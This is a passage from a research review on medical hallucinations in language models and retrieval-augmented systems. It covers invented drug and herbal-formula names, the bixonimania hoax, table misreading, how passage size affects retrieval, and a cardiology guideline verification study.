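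GPT-5 was right 97.5% of the time on the microbe test, far better than on the clinical cases without a warning. The subjects differ, but the format probably explains part of the gap. In the microbe test, each question was only about the false name, and the prompt offered a way to decline. In the clinical cases, the false detail was one of many, and the model also had the rest of the case to discuss.

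Ordinary retrieval would not necessarily expose a false name. If a user asked for the dose of "dimicillin", the search would probably return passages about real penicillins. The model might respond that none of them mentions dimicillin, or it might give a real penicillin's dose as the dose of dimicillin.

### When the source is false

A model can also report a non-existent treatment or disease because a document describes it as real. The best-known case in medicine is bixonimania, a skin condition that University of Gothenburg researcher Almira Osmanovic Thunström and her team made up. It supposedly discoloured the eyelids of people who spent too long in front of screens.

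Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* reports that the team published two blog posts and two preprints (papers that journals have not yet reviewed) about the condition in early 2024. The team made the hoax obvious to anyone who read the papers. The lead author's name translates as "lying loser", the team thanked colleagues on the Starship Enterprise in the acknowledgements, and one paper states that it is entirely made up.

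By April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot was calling bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini was attributing it to blue light. ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might fit the disease. Some of these answers were to questions that named bixonimania, but in others the chatbots introduced the name when asked about discoloured eyelids and blue light.

In an interview for Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström said that when she described only the symptoms, chatbots first suggested real conditions such as conjunctivitis and allergies. They suggested bixonimania, the made-up disease, after she had ruled out other explanations and mentioned screens and blue light.

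It is unclear whether the chatbots found the condition through live search or learned about it in training. Osmanovic Thunström designed the hoax around Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that developers use to train models, but she notes that chatbots also take in current information from the internet. The chatbots repeated the claim within months of its publication, which left developers little time to collect new data and train and release a model. Live search therefore seems the more likely explanation for at least some of the answers.

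Researchers were fooled too, and cited one of the preprints in a peer-reviewed paper that described bixonimania as an emerging condition. This gave later searches a more respectable source to find. The journal, *Cureus*, has since retracted the paper, according to *‘Bixonimania’ Is a Fake Disease*.

Bixonimania is a single hoax about a disease, but a controlled experiment found similar behaviour with treatments. Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, took 203 questions that compared a treatment with an alternative, along with reports of the clinical trials that answered them. They then replaced the treatment's name throughout the questions and reports with one of four things:

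- a made-up word, such as "blirbex"
- a different real treatment
- an everyday object, such as a bowling ball
- a toxic or illegal substance, such as mustard gas

Nine models answered the questions without a live search, because the researchers put the altered reports directly into the prompt. A model in a RAG system would be in much the same position if its search returned a false document.

The models were more likely to answer "uncertain" about the substituted treatments when they did not have the reports. When given the reports, they mostly reached the same conclusions as for the original treatment, whatever had replaced it. Even with a prompt that encouraged scepticism, the substitutions raised the share of "uncertain" answers by an average of less than 13 percentage points in every model. A model with extra medical training did no better than the others.

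Some models did detect something odd. One response included a warning that cocaine would not be part of HIV treatment and that the article might be unreliable. Another explained the problem away with the suggestion that "SIM card" might mean a flat, possibly absorbable material.

The bowling balls and mustard gas are stronger evidence of a fault than the made-up words. A doctor who read two trials of "blirbex" might reasonably conclude it was a new drug, since new drugs have unfamiliar names. A model that rejected every name it didn't recognise could not report on newly approved drugs, so an unfamiliar name needs checking against an outside source, such as a drug register.

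### Does retrieval reduce the number of invented names?

No published experiment appears to count invented drug names in the same system with and without retrieval. The closest comparison comes from *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review*, in which a model checked 213 prescriptions for problems, once on its own and once with added drug information, including details from package inserts.

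| | Model alone | With drug information |
|---|---|---|
| Problems flagged | 101 | 94 |
| Flags that were hallucinations | 42 | 10 |
| Prescriptions with a hallucination | 19.7% | 4.7% |

The added information removed about three-quarters of the hallucinations, and the model still raised nearly as many flags. Flags that were not hallucinations rose from 59 to 84. Because the model reviewed the same prescriptions both times, differences between patients cannot explain the improvement.

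The 42 original hallucinations were 19 errors in dosing advice, 16 made-up drug interactions and 7 false uses, and none was an invented drug name. The task made an invented name unlikely, because every prescription already listed its drugs. The study is therefore good evidence that supplying the right text reduces made-up details about real drugs, but it can't show whether the same text would prevent invented names.

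Eight of the ten remaining hallucinations were errors about drug interactions, mostly in prescriptions that combined more than two drugs. The researchers suggest that the model may still have gone beyond the supplied text when information about several drugs overlapped.

Retrieval should prevent some invented names, because when a passage names the right product, the model can copy that name instead of constructing one. If the search finds no relevant passage and the model answers anyway, it lacks the same information it would lack without retrieval.

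When a user's question names a drug that does not exist, the type of search probably matters more than whether the system searches at all. Looking up the exact name in a complete drug register can show that it isn't listed, while a similarity search tends to hide this by returning the closest real drugs.

Retrieval can introduce new errors when the documents are false, because it exposes the model to claims it never learned in training. A chatbot that searches only a hospital's approved guidelines runs much less risk than one that searches the open web. Restricting the search to peer-reviewed papers would help less than it might seem, because bixonimania got into one of those too.

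## How do Chinese herbal formulas get invented or misdescribed?

Language models often misdescribe Chinese herbal formulas by guessing the ingredients from the name and adding common herbs. Some models also prescribe the same formula for unrelated illnesses. Retrieving official recipes corrects many ingredient errors, but in one experiment the model still accepted more than a third of the false recipes it was given.

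### What a formula consists of

A full record of a formula gives its name, its ingredients (mostly herbs, but sometimes minerals or animal products) and their doses, how to process and prepare them, and what the formula treats. In traditional theory, each ingredient also has a role: the sovereign treats the main problem, ministers strengthen the sovereign's effect, assistants treat secondary symptoms or limit side effects, and couriers guide the formula to the right part of the body. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence for Traditional Chinese Medicine classic formula development*, point out that the same herb can play different roles in different formulas. An answer can therefore list the right herbs but misstate their roles.

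Practitioners choose a formula to match the patient's syndrome, a pattern they identify from the symptoms, tongue and pulse. Two patients with the same disease may have different syndromes and need different formulas.

Traditional rules also forbid certain pairs of ingredients. The best-known list, the Eighteen Incompatibilities, includes licorice and kansui root. A formula with 12 ingredients has 66 pairs to check (12 × 11 ÷ 2).

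According to Huang and colleagues, one standard dictionary of formulas has 99,584 named entries, including synonyms and modified versions. Formulas are easy to confuse because one recipe can have several names and different recipes can have very similar names. The table shows two records from a collection that Zhang, Hao and colleagues assembled from Chinese databases (*ZhiFangDanTai*, 2025).

| | Halloysite Decoction | Halloysitum Rubrum Decoction |
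|---|---|---|
| Used for | Chronic intestinal bleeding | Bloody dysentery after childbirth |
| Shared ingredients | Halloysite (a clay), coptis, magnolia bark, licorice, angelica | The same five, with red halloysite specified |
| Other ingredients | None | Sanguisorba root, dried ginger |

A flat search for either formula could easily return both. If the model then added ginger to the first formula, the recipe would be wrong even though ginger appeared in the retrieved text.

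Recipes also vary between editions of the classical texts. Huang and colleagues recommend that databases record which version a recipe comes from, as well as the plant species, the part used, the processing and the proportions. Without these details, a system can merge two versions into a recipe that no text contains. Doses are also hard to convert to modern units. The second record in the table gives the dose as three *qianbi*, an old measure based on how much powder a coin could scoop up. A model that converts this dose to grams has to choose a value for the *qianbi*.

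The language of the sources causes further errors. Hua, Wei and colleagues (2026) note in *LingLanMedBench* that the texts often use metaphors rooted in classical Chinese. Even an everyday technical term such as *qingre* ("clearing heat") may refer to lowering a fever, reducing inflammation or regulating metabolism. A search can therefore match the term in a text that uses it in a different sense from the question.

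Some collections also contain details that a model wrote. Zhang and colleagues' original records lacked roles, contraindications, and tongue and pulse signs. The team annotated 50 records as examples. DeepSeek, a Chinese language model, then filled in the rest from each formula's name and ingredients. If DeepSeek made up a contraindication, a system searching these records would present it as retrieved evidence.

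### Guessing ingredients from the name

Li, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Do "New Snow Tablets" Contain Snow?*, tested eight models on the ingredients of ready-made Chinese medicines. The researchers picked 220 products at random from China's pharmacopoeia, the official book of drug standards, and asked the models to list each product's ingredients without retrieval. Three were general models, and the researchers classed the other five as specialised in Chinese medicine.

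All eight got most of the lists wrong. The table shows three of the answers.

| Product | Official ingredients | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Saiga Horn Capsules | Saiga antelope horn and nine others | BianCang listed only the horn |
| Xinnaojian Tablets | Tea leaves | HuatuoGPT2 listed ten ingredients, none of them tea |
| Sanqi Shangyao Capsules | Sanqi and seven others | BianCang listed 17 ingredients, 12 of them wrong |

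BianCang and HuatuoGPT2 are both specialised models. In the first answer, BianCang apparently inferred the ingredients from the product's name. HuatuoGPT2 gave the same answer about the tea tablets when the researchers asked whether tea leaves were the only ingredient. The third answer could be dangerous, because one of the 12 wrong ingredients was powdered nux vomica seed, which contains strychnine.

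The models also overused common herbs. Licorice is in 55 of the 220 products, but one version of BianCang listed it for 153, so at least 98 of those answers were wrong. Licorice was the most common ingredient in the sample, which makes it the best single guess for an unknown formula, but that guess would be wrong three times out of four. Many of the rarer herbs never appeared in the model's answers.

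A model's answer looks the same whether it is based on information about the product or guessed from the product's name, as with invented drug names that have familiar endings.

### What changed with retrieval

Li and colleagues measured the effect of retrieval on an easier task. They showed a model a product's name and a list of ingredients, and asked whether the two matched. The list was correct for 110 products, and for the other 110 they had replaced half of the ingredients with wrong ones.

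The retrieval system gave Llama3-Chinese-8B the ten most relevant pharmacopoeia entries for each question. The counts below are calculated from the precision and recall the researchers reported.

| Model | Correct lists accepted | False lists accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 87 of 110 | 76 of 110 | 55.0% |
| HuatuoGPT2-7B | 18 of 110 | 4 of 110 | 56.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 46 of 110 | 0 of 110 | 70.9% |
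| Llama3-Chinese-8B | 110 of 110 | 110 of 110 | 50.0% |
| Llama3-Chinese-8B with retrieval | 110 of 110 | 39 of 110 | 82.3% |

Without retrieval, Llama answered "yes" every time, which takes no knowledge of the products. With retrieval, it still accepted every correct list and rejected 71 of the false ones.

The 39 remaining errors were all false recipes that Llama accepted. The researchers do not report whether the search had found the right entry in those cases. A better search would help only where the entry was missing, in which case Llama may have gone back to answering "yes". Where the search had found the entry, Llama failed to compare two lists correctly, perhaps because the search also returned nine other entries.

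Retrieval may not account for all of the improvement. The retrieval system's prompt also included warnings, absent from the basic question, not to take product names literally and to be careful about common herbs. Testing the warnings without the pharmacopoeia entries would have separated the two effects.

The systems also differ in the kinds of errors they make, which accuracy alone doesn't show. DeepSeek accepted no false lists even without retrieval, but it rejected 64 correct ones. A pharmacist looking for wrong recipes might prefer a tool that flags too many correct ones to a tool that misses 39 of 110 errors.

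Li and colleagues do not report how retrieval affected the first task, in which the model writes the list itself, so it remains unclear how many made-up ingredients retrieval would prevent. That task is closer to what a doctor or patient would ask. They also tested retrieval with only one small model.

### Writing a prescription for a patient

Larger and newer models also do poorly at writing a prescription from scratch. Hua and colleagues tested 14 models, including GPT-5, on 2,000 cases from well-known practitioners. The best accuracy was 90.6% when the models chose the original prescription from five options, but the best F1 score was 32.7 out of 100 when they wrote it themselves. A model that lists 12 herbs would score 33.3 if four of them were among the practitioner's 12.

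A low F1 score does not prove that a prescription is bad. Hua and colleagues acknowledge that the same case can have several legitimate treatments, but the score counts every departure from the original prescription as an error. Their measure of dose error covers only the herbs that match the original, so a prescription with no matching herbs gets an error of zero.

Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Versus Physicians in Traditional Chinese Medicine*, had experts judge the answers instead. They gave 60 real outpatient cases to 16 models available in September 2025. Sixty practising physicians each took six cases that suited their expertise. Five senior specialists then scored the reports on nine aspects, including the diagnosis, ingredients and doses, without knowing who had written them.

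The best general models outscored the physicians. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.67 points higher on average on a five-point scale and did better in 58 of the 60 cases. Seven junior physicians improved by 0.84 points after seeing DeepSeek's suggestions, although they had already worked through the same cases once.

The general models scored high but still added details to cases. GPT-5's report on a patient with kidney disease included atrial fibrillation and a history related to anticoagulants, neither of which was in the physicians' reports. Gemini 2.5 Pro added insomnia to a case of cough, which led it to add sour jujube seed, a real herb, to the prescription as a sedative.

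Xie and colleagues give examples of these additions but no counts. They describe the additions relative to the physicians' more concise reports, so some of the extra diagnoses may have had a basis in the patient's notes.

Models overused common herbs here too. The share of prescriptions containing licorice was 26 percentage points higher for the models than for the physicians. Most of the leading general models also prescribed more ingredients and a larger total dose. In the 37 cases where both groups used bupleurum root, the models prescribed 7.6 g more on average.

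### The same formula for everyone

Three of the four specialised models made the cruder error of reusing the same diagnoses and prescriptions for unrelated patients. These counts are for two of them.

| Model | Repeated answer | Cases out of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| BianCang | "Feiwei disease" | 42 |
| BianCang | "Feiwei decoction" | 27 |
| HuatuoGPT-2 | Tianma Gouteng decoction | 32 |
| HuatuoGPT-2 | Acute icteric hepatitis, a liver disease | 17 |

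BianCang diagnosed *feiwei*, a wasting disorder of the lungs in traditional Chinese medicine, in a patient with kidney disease and in another whose breast cancer had spread. HuatuoGPT-2 diagnosed hepatitis in a patient with delayed periods and polycystic ovary syndrome.

BianCang had looked much better in earlier testing, with 78.9% accuracy at identifying syndromes, according to *Tuning and clinical application of large language models in Traditional Chinese Medicine* (Han, Yang and colleagues, 2026). That figure is hard to reconcile with giving 70% of a varied group of outpatients the same diagnosis.

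One possible cause is the sample report that Xie and colleagues gave every model to show the required format. A small model might copy its content as well as its layout, much as LLaVA copied from other patients' X-ray reports. But copying alone would not explain why BianCang and HuatuoGPT-2, which received the same sample, defaulted to different formulas. Their extra training may also have made certain answers too likely.

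### Invented, or wrong for the patient?

Inventing a formula is a different error from prescribing a real one for the wrong patient. Looking up an invented formula should find no match. But a model could correctly list the ingredients of Tianma Gouteng decoction, a real formula, and still prescribe it for an illness it isn't meant to treat. Looking up the recipe would not catch that error, so a reviewer would have to compare the formula's uses with the patient's condition.

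"Feiwei decoction" is harder to classify. The name adds "decoction" to the name of the disease, so a model could easily make it up, but a real formula could also have that name. A reviewer would need to find a recorded formula with the same name and compare its ingredients with those in the answer.

Modified formulas make the distinction harder to draw, because physicians often add or remove herbs to suit a patient. Xie and colleagues found that Qwen3 often made up its own names for prescriptions and labelled them as modified formulas. A newly named combination becomes an invented prescription if the answer presents it as a classical formula, but the new name is not false in itself. Anyone counting such errors would have to decide how many ingredients can change before the original name no longer applies.

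### Can models recognise a false answer?

Han, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TCMPHal*, created a dataset of 10,000 question-and-answer pairs with hallucination labels to test whether models can detect hallucinations about Chinese medicines. They tested a range of models alone, with added knowledge, and with search-engine results. The search results barely helped models that reason before answering.

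This experiment was quite different from the New Snow Tablets study, so it doesn't necessarily conflict with the large gain found there. Li and colleagues gave official recipes to a small model that had been accepting every list. A reasoning model performs better to begin with, and a search engine may return a shop's product description or a page about a similarly named product.

Reliable labels are also hard to produce. *Hallu-TCM* (Yue, 2024) built an earlier dataset from GPT-4's answers to 1,260 exam questions on Chinese medicine. Another model, Qwen-Max, judged each answer several times. Unanimous judgments became labels, and graduate students helped settle the disputed cases. Repeated judging can reveal where Qwen-Max is uncertain, but it can't catch a mistake the model makes every time. If GPT-4 wrongly said that a formula contained licorice and Qwen-Max judged that answer correct every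 time, the dataset would label it as correct.

### A proposed classification

Huang and colleagues proposed three categories of hallucination for this field in October 2026. The examples below are illustrative.

| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Ambiguous terms | A text uses *qingre* for lowering a fever, and the model recommends the formula for a metabolic disorder. |
| Broken compatibility rules | The model combines licorice with kansui root without a warning. |
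| Confused syndromes | Two syndromes share symptoms, and the model prescribes the formula for the wrong one. |

The researchers based the categories on published studies and their own analysis of what diagnosis requires. They consider only the second category unique to Chinese medicine, since other specialised fields also have conditions that look alike and ambiguous terms.

Nobody has yet validated the classification. Huang and colleagues want to test it with a proposed benchmark called TCM-Hallu. Until someone builds it, there is no way to know how common each type of error is or whether experts would classify errors the same way.

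The classification also leaves out some of the most obvious errors. None of its three categories clearly covers invented formula names, or HuatuoGPT2's list of ten ingredients for tablets made only from tea. BianCang's lung diagnosis for a kidney patient fits the third category only loosely, because that category is for syndromes that resemble each other. A model that regularly makes up recipes could therefore score well on a benchmark limited to these three types.

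Broken compatibility rules should be the easiest type to test because the forbidden pairs are already written down, but the benchmark would need to allow for exceptions. The classical formula Gansui Banxia decoction contains licorice and kansui root, which are a forbidden pair, so a test that treated every such pair as a hallucination would mark the correct recipe as false.

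## What is lost when the retrieved passages are too coarse?

A coarse passage, such as a whole recommendation table, holds many facts. Each has little effect on the passage's embedding, so the search may rank the passage too low for a question about one of them. If the search does find the passage, the model may still give a dose or recommendation from the wrong row. Smaller passages help with both problems, but a very small one can lose the heading or condition that shows which patients it applies to.

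### How a fact gets diluted

Suppose a passage contains n facts, and its embedding p is the average of the embeddings the facts would have on their own. Each of those has length 1, and the facts are completely unrelated, so any two have a cosine of 0. One fact matches the question exactly, so it has the same embedding as the question, q. Multiplying q by p gives 1/n, because the other facts contribute nothing. The length of p is 1/√n, so

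cos(q, p) = (1/n) / (1/√n) = 1/√n

The matching fact would have a cosine similarity of 1 with the query if it were embedded on its own. In a passage with three other facts, the similarity drops to 0.5. A passage about a similar drug with a similarity of 0.6 would then rank higher, even though it doesn't contain the answer.

The rows of a real table usually share a subject, which raises the table's score but also the score of every other table on that subject. Suppose any two facts about the subject have a cosine similarity of 0.5. The table below compares a passage that contains the matching fact with an equally long one that doesn't.

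| Facts per passage | Cosine with the matching fact | Cosine without it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| 10 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| 25 | 0.72 | 0.69 |

At 25 facts, the two passages are almost tied, and a small difference in wording could put the wrong one first. Embedding models don't simply average sentences, so these numbers only illustrate the effect.

Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem with real embedding models in *Semantically Similar, Yet Not Answerable*, using a test built from general databases. Each of the 209 questions had a group of nearly identical tables, only one of which held the answer. The best embedding model ranked a table from the right group first for 67.0% of questions, but it ranked the table with the answer first for only 18.2%, about what it would have achieved by picking at random within the group.

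The models' results also depended little on which value belonged to which row. Shuffling the values within each column lowered one model's success rate only from 37% to 31%. A dose table with its doses in the wrong rows could therefore have nearly the same embedding as the correct one.

Within a single table, searching individual rows worked much better than searching blocks of ten lines, which fits the dilution argument. But when Tian and colleagues cut each row down to the details needed for the answer, the same model found the right table in its top five results 70% of the time, down from 80%, so the details they removed had helped the search.

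An embedding can miss details even in a short text. *Dense Retrievers Can Fail on Simple Queries* (2025) tested searches of image captions that averaged 31 tokens, and a search for "purple flower" returned captions about purple butterflies. Training a small embedding model on detailed keywords raised its score on these searches from 78.9 to 88.6 out of 100, but its score on a product search fell from 64.6 to 58.3, possibly because it gave minor details too much weight. Smaller passages dilute details less, but they don't guarantee that an embedding captures the detail a doctor asks about.

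### Reading the wrong row

Suppose a retrieved table gives a dose of 20 mg for patients under 75 and 10 mg for older patients, and the model recommends 20 mg for an 80-year-old. The dose comes from the right document and concerns the right drug, so the entity check that Caruzzo and colleagues proposed would not catch the error. (This example is made up.)

Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Read Tables Carelessly*, measured how often models misread a table in their prompt. They counted an answer as faulty if it cited a wrong value, confused rows or columns, or left out rows that the question required. Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged the answers, given the correct ones, and a manual check found its judgments 92.7% accurate. The table shows results for questions about Wikipedia tables.

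| Model | Answers with a table-reading error |
|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 5.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 14.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 35.5% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 46.5% |

Telling Qwen3-8B not to omit or miscite anything lowered its rate of these errors only to 12.5%. On questions about financial reports, the rate was 33.6%. Nearly half of its faulty answers to the Wikipedia questions still ended with the correct result, so a test that checks only the final answer would miss those errors, but a doctor reading the explanation would still see the wrong number.

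Larger models may well do better, since error rates fell as model size increased in the Qwen3 family. None of the tables came from a clinical guideline.

The closest medical evidence is an older study, *Optimization of hepatological clinical guidelines interpretation by large language models*, in which Kresevic, Giuffrè and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 Turbo about the European hepatitis C guideline. They did not cut the guideline into passages, so the results mostly reflect how well the model could read it.

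| What the model received | Accuracy on table questions | Accuracy on text questions |
|---|---|---|
| No guideline | 28% | 62% |
| The guideline before reformatting | 44% | 86% |
| Cleaned text, with tables as data files | 60% | 90% |
| Consistently structured text, with tables as lists | 96% | 90% |

The last step raised accuracy on table questions by 36 points and had no effect on text questions, so the table format was probably the main cause. A written list can put the drug, patient group and dose in one sentence, but the model has to match them up itself in a table. However, the study had only five table questions, and judging by the percentages, the researchers asked each one five times.

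Software can also damage a table before the model sees it. *Semantic Search of FDA Guidance Documents Using Generative AI* tested a search tool for documents from the US drug regulator. When the researchers classified the worst answers, they put misread PDF tables in a separate category from failed searches and hallucinations.

### When a passage is too small

In the kidney example at the start, the passage with the correct dose did not name the drug, because the name was in a heading that ended up in a different passage. Smaller passages make this more common.

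*Beyond Top-K* (2026) found that, in non-medical documents, 67.4% of 800-character passages containing numbers did not state the unit, compared with 18.0% of 2,000-character passages. A program then looked back up to 200 lines for the rows that gave the unit and year, and copied them into the passage. This reduced the 18.0% to 0.3%, but between 27% and 30% of passages still lacked a year, whatever their size.

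Unlike a dose without a unit, "Give 10 mg once a day" looks like a full instruction even if the heading above it in the source was "Children under 12". A model that receives only this sentence can't tell that it doesn't apply to an adult.

*Dense X Retrieval* (2023) proposed searching propositions, short statements that each contain one fact and the context needed to understand it. In the kidney example, the proposition would be "Patients taking drug A whose creatinine clearance is below 30 mL/min should take 250 mg once a day." This avoids both dilution and missing headings. But the method has trouble with questions that require combining several facts from a long text, because no single proposition contains the answer.

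Another option is to search with small passages but give the model larger ones. *Pursuing Best Industrial Practices for Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Medical Domain* (2026) describes a version in which the system matches the question to a short segment, then returns a passage twice as long that contains the segment. The short segment limits dilution, and the longer passage restores some of the context. If the heading is outside that passage, the system still has to copy it in.

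### Which way of cutting works best?

Gomez-Cabello, Prabha and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Evaluation of Advanced Chunking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation in Large Language Models*, compared four methods on 30 questions about recovery from nose surgery. They combined several textbook chapters into one document and cut it in four ways:

- **Fixed size:** pieces of up to 1,000 characters, with some overlap
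- **Topic clusters:** six groups of sentences that used similar words
- **Propositions:** single facts that a language model extracted and then grouped into passages of up to about 500 words
- **Adaptive:** passages of up to about 500 words that ended when the topic changed, each with a short generated heading

Gemini 1.0 Pro answered each question from the top five passages, and two doctors rated the answers.

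| Method | Fully accurate | At least partly accurate | Relevant share of retrieved passages | Share of relevant passages found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed size | 13% | 50% | 17% | 40% |
| Topic clusters | 30% | 73% | 33% | 75% |
| Propositions | 33% | 73% | 39% | 71% |
| Adaptive | 50% | 87% | 50% | 88% |

The abstract reports 87% accuracy for the adaptive method and 50% for fixed size, but these figures count partly accurate answers as accurate. Only half of the adaptive method's 30 answers were fully accurate, and four conflicted with accepted practice. The adaptive method's advantage over fixed size was the only statistically significant difference in accuracy.

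In one example, patients were instructed to start rinsing the nose with salt water after the surgeon removed the splints, but not during active bleeding. Among the other methods, fixed-size cutting could separate this instruction from its timing or the warning. Topic clusters separated exceptions from the rules they qualified, and propositions split instructions into facts that the model then had to reassemble.

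Better boundaries may not have caused the whole improvement. An adaptive passage could be about three times as long as a fixed-size one, so retrieving five of them could give the model much more text. The generated headings may also have helped, but the researchers did not test them separately. The paper also describes the fixed-size method in two incompatible ways, as pieces of up to 1,000 characters and as windows of 250 to 600 tokens.

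A larger comparison found no best passage size. Stepanyan and McDermott (2026), in *A Systematic Study of Biomedical Retrieval Pipeline Trade-offs in Performance and Efficiency*, searched open-access medical papers using passages of 64 to 2,048 tokens. For each of 250 queries, a language model compared the passages retrieved at two different sizes and chose the more helpful ones. Across all queries, passages of each size were chosen in between 48.4% and 51.6% of their comparisons, which is close to chance.

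The average combined opposite trends. Retrieval for exam-style questions worked best with 128-token passages and got steadily worse as passages got longer, while retrieval for scientific queries kept improving up to 2,048 tokens. A question about one fact probably suffers more from dilution, and a research question needs more context. But the study judged only the passages, not whether a model would have read them correctly, so it could have missed errors such as taking a dose from the wrong row of a table.

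Splitting long documents into passages is still much better than searching only their openings. In *When Cases Get Rare*, one embedding model ranked the right document first 35.2% of the time when given only the first 512 tokens of each document. Splitting the documents into overlapping 512-token passages raised this to 62.9%. Splitting long questions as well raised it only to 64.3%, and made no difference for a second model.

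Researchers sometimes blame coarse passages for poor results without testing that explanation. *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support* reports that retrieval slightly lowered two models' scores and suggests coarse passages as one possible cause. The models' responses often included a note that the excerpts did not contain the answer, but it may also have been missing from the guidelines themselves.

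### Should every question get the same number of passages?

A question about one dose may need a single passage, while a question about a patient's whole hospital stay may need ten. A system that retrieves a fixed number of passages (k) for every question returns irrelevant text for the first and misses evidence for the second. The problem gets worse as passages get smaller, because the same answer is spread over more of them.

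Chouhan and Gertz (2025), in *heiDS at ArchEHR-QA 2025*, tried choosing k separately for each question. Their task was to answer patients' questions from excerpts of their medical records, with each sentence as a passage. Among their rules, "elbow" cuts the ranked list where the similarity scores change from high to low, and "surprise" sets a cut-off using the statistics of extreme values. The table shows how well some of the rules found the essential sentences in 20 test cases.

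| Rule | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = 3 | 53% | 32% | 0.36 |
| k = 10 | 43% | 71% | 0.50 |
| k = 20 | 35% | 89% | 0.49 |
| k = 54 (every sentence) | 33% | 100% | 0.49 |
| Elbow | 48% | 66% | 0.50 |
| Surprise | 36% | 64% | 0.42 |

Varying k made almost no difference to the answers. The best version scored 0.36 overall, compared with 0.35 for a fixed k of 10 or 15. The task organisers' own system, which gave the model every sentence, also scored 0.36. These records had at most 54 sentences, so leaving some out saved little. A full hospital record would be much longer, and Chouhan and Gertz argue that a system would then need to select which sentences to give the model.

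A cut-off based on similarity scores also inherits the mistakes in those scores. In the kidney example, the three passages scored 0.86, 0.81 and 0.74. A rule that cuts at the biggest drop would discard the third passage, which contains the correct dose.

Raising k, the number of passages retrieved, can also make answers worse. Tian and colleagues' answering model had an F1 of 0.755 when it received only the right table, but 0.330 at best when it received the top five. The top five included the right table for about two-thirds of the questions, so F1 should have been about 0.50 if the extra tables had done no harm.

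Judging whether each passage can answer the question looks more promising than cutting passages by similarity. When Tian and colleagues had a second model re-rank the top ten tables this way, the right table came first for 57.4% of questions, up from 18.2%. A system could also use such judgments to decide how many passages to keep, but the study didn't test that.

### What finer passages caught in cardiology answers

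Masimov and colleagues ran the most detailed study of passage size with clinical guidelines. Their models wrote answers without retrieval and used it only to check them, so the study shows what a verifier can catch with finer passages, but not whether a model makes fewer errors when it reads finer passages before answering.

The researchers wrote 160 questions about four European cardiology guidelines published between 2021 and 2025. Of these, 100 described a patient from a published case report, and 60 asked about specific facts. A practising internist approved them all and corrected 40.

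The team also turned the guidelines into 627 records, checked every table by hand against the original, and built two collections from the records. The coarse collection had 525 passages and kept each recommendation table whole. The atomic collection had 1,035 and put each recommendation in its own passage, with its strength and level of evidence attached. Ordinary text was the same in both.

The system worked in five steps:

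1. GPT-5.4 wrote an answer of six or seven sentences from memory, with instructions to be specific and not to hedge.
2. GPT-4.1-mini split the answer into single claims.
3. The system retrieved five passages for each claim about the guidelines.
4. GPT-4.1-mini, acting as the verifier, judged from those passages whether the claim was supported, contradicted or impossible to verify.
5. GPT-5.4 rewrote any contradicted claims, and the system checked the new answer, for up to three rounds.

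Masimov and colleagues ran this with four retrieval set-ups, three times each, producing 1,920 final answers (160 × 4 × 3). Within each run, all four set-ups checked the same original answer, so differences in the first check came from retrieval and from chance variation in the verifier. Two set-ups used filters that limited the search to the right guideline, or to the right section of it.

The manual review of the 606 claims flagged in the first check found 284 true hallucinations. These amounted to 59 distinct errors, because the same error often appeared in several runs or set-ups.

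| Retrieval set-up | Claims flagged | True hallucinations | Distinct errors caught, out of 59 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse passages | 141 | 63 (44.7%) | 42 |
| Atomic passages | 154 | 72 (46.8%) | 42 |
| Atomic, right guideline only | 157 | 71 (45.2%) | 43 |
| Atomic, right guideline and section | 154 | 78 (50.6%) | 47 |

Using atomic passages caught nine more hallucinations than using coarse ones, but no more distinct errors. Limiting the search to the right section gave the clearest improvement, catching five more distinct errors than atomic passages alone. This probably worked by removing similar recommendations for other conditions, since limiting the search to the right guideline as a whole made almost no difference.

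The researchers had written each question from a known section, so they could set that filter to the right one. In practice, a doctor may not know the section, and the system would have to identify it, which is one purpose of tree-based retrieval.

### Half the flags were wrong

Only 47% of the flagged claims were true hallucinations. The verifier had wrongly flagged another 235 (39%) that agreed with the guideline. The rest came from the differences between sources and guideline versions described earlier. Counting every flagged claim as a hallucination would have about doubled the reported number.

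A second check by GPT-5.4, using the same passages, confirmed 82% of the true hallucinations but also agreed with 113 of the verifier's 235 mistakes. Its agreement therefore did not reliably show that the verifier was right.

A single run caught only 36–41% of the 59 errors, while three runs together caught 71–80%. Masimov and colleagues recommend three runs when it is important to find as many errors as possible. However, each run apparently began with a newly written answer, so some errors may not have been present in every run, and checking one answer three times might help less.

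The four set-ups together caught all 59 errors because the researchers checked only the claims that at least one set-up had flagged. Any errors that all four missed are not in the total.

Most of the errors were small departures from the guideline:

| Type of error | Number of distinct errors |
|---|---|
| Wrong number, such as a threshold or dose | 25 |
| Wrong strength or logic, such as "is recommended" for "should be considered" | 14 |
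| Wrong formal class or level of evidence | 8 |
| Wrong group of patients | 6 |
| Guideline cited for something it doesn't contain | 6 |

Errors such as a shifted threshold are hard to catch with coarse passages because the correct and incorrect versions have nearly the same wording. To detect one, the verifier needs the exact table row and must read the number correctly.

### What correction fixed and what it broke

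Correction fully fixed 38 of the 59 errors and weakened the wording of eight more. But the verifier also wrongly flagged 75 distinct claims that were already correct, and when GPT-5.4 was instructed to fix them, it replaced 15 with errors.

After the last round, the verifier still rejected 76 claims in the final answers:

| Claim in the final answer | Number |
|---|---|
| Original hallucination that correction had not resolved | 26 |
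| Error that correction had introduced | 17 |
| Error from a different guideline version | 3 |
| Other new error | 3 |
| Correct claim that the verifier had wrongly rejected | 27 |

Correction introduced 17 of the 49 genuine errors (35%). Those 49 errors appeared in only 32 of the 1,920 final answers (1.7%).

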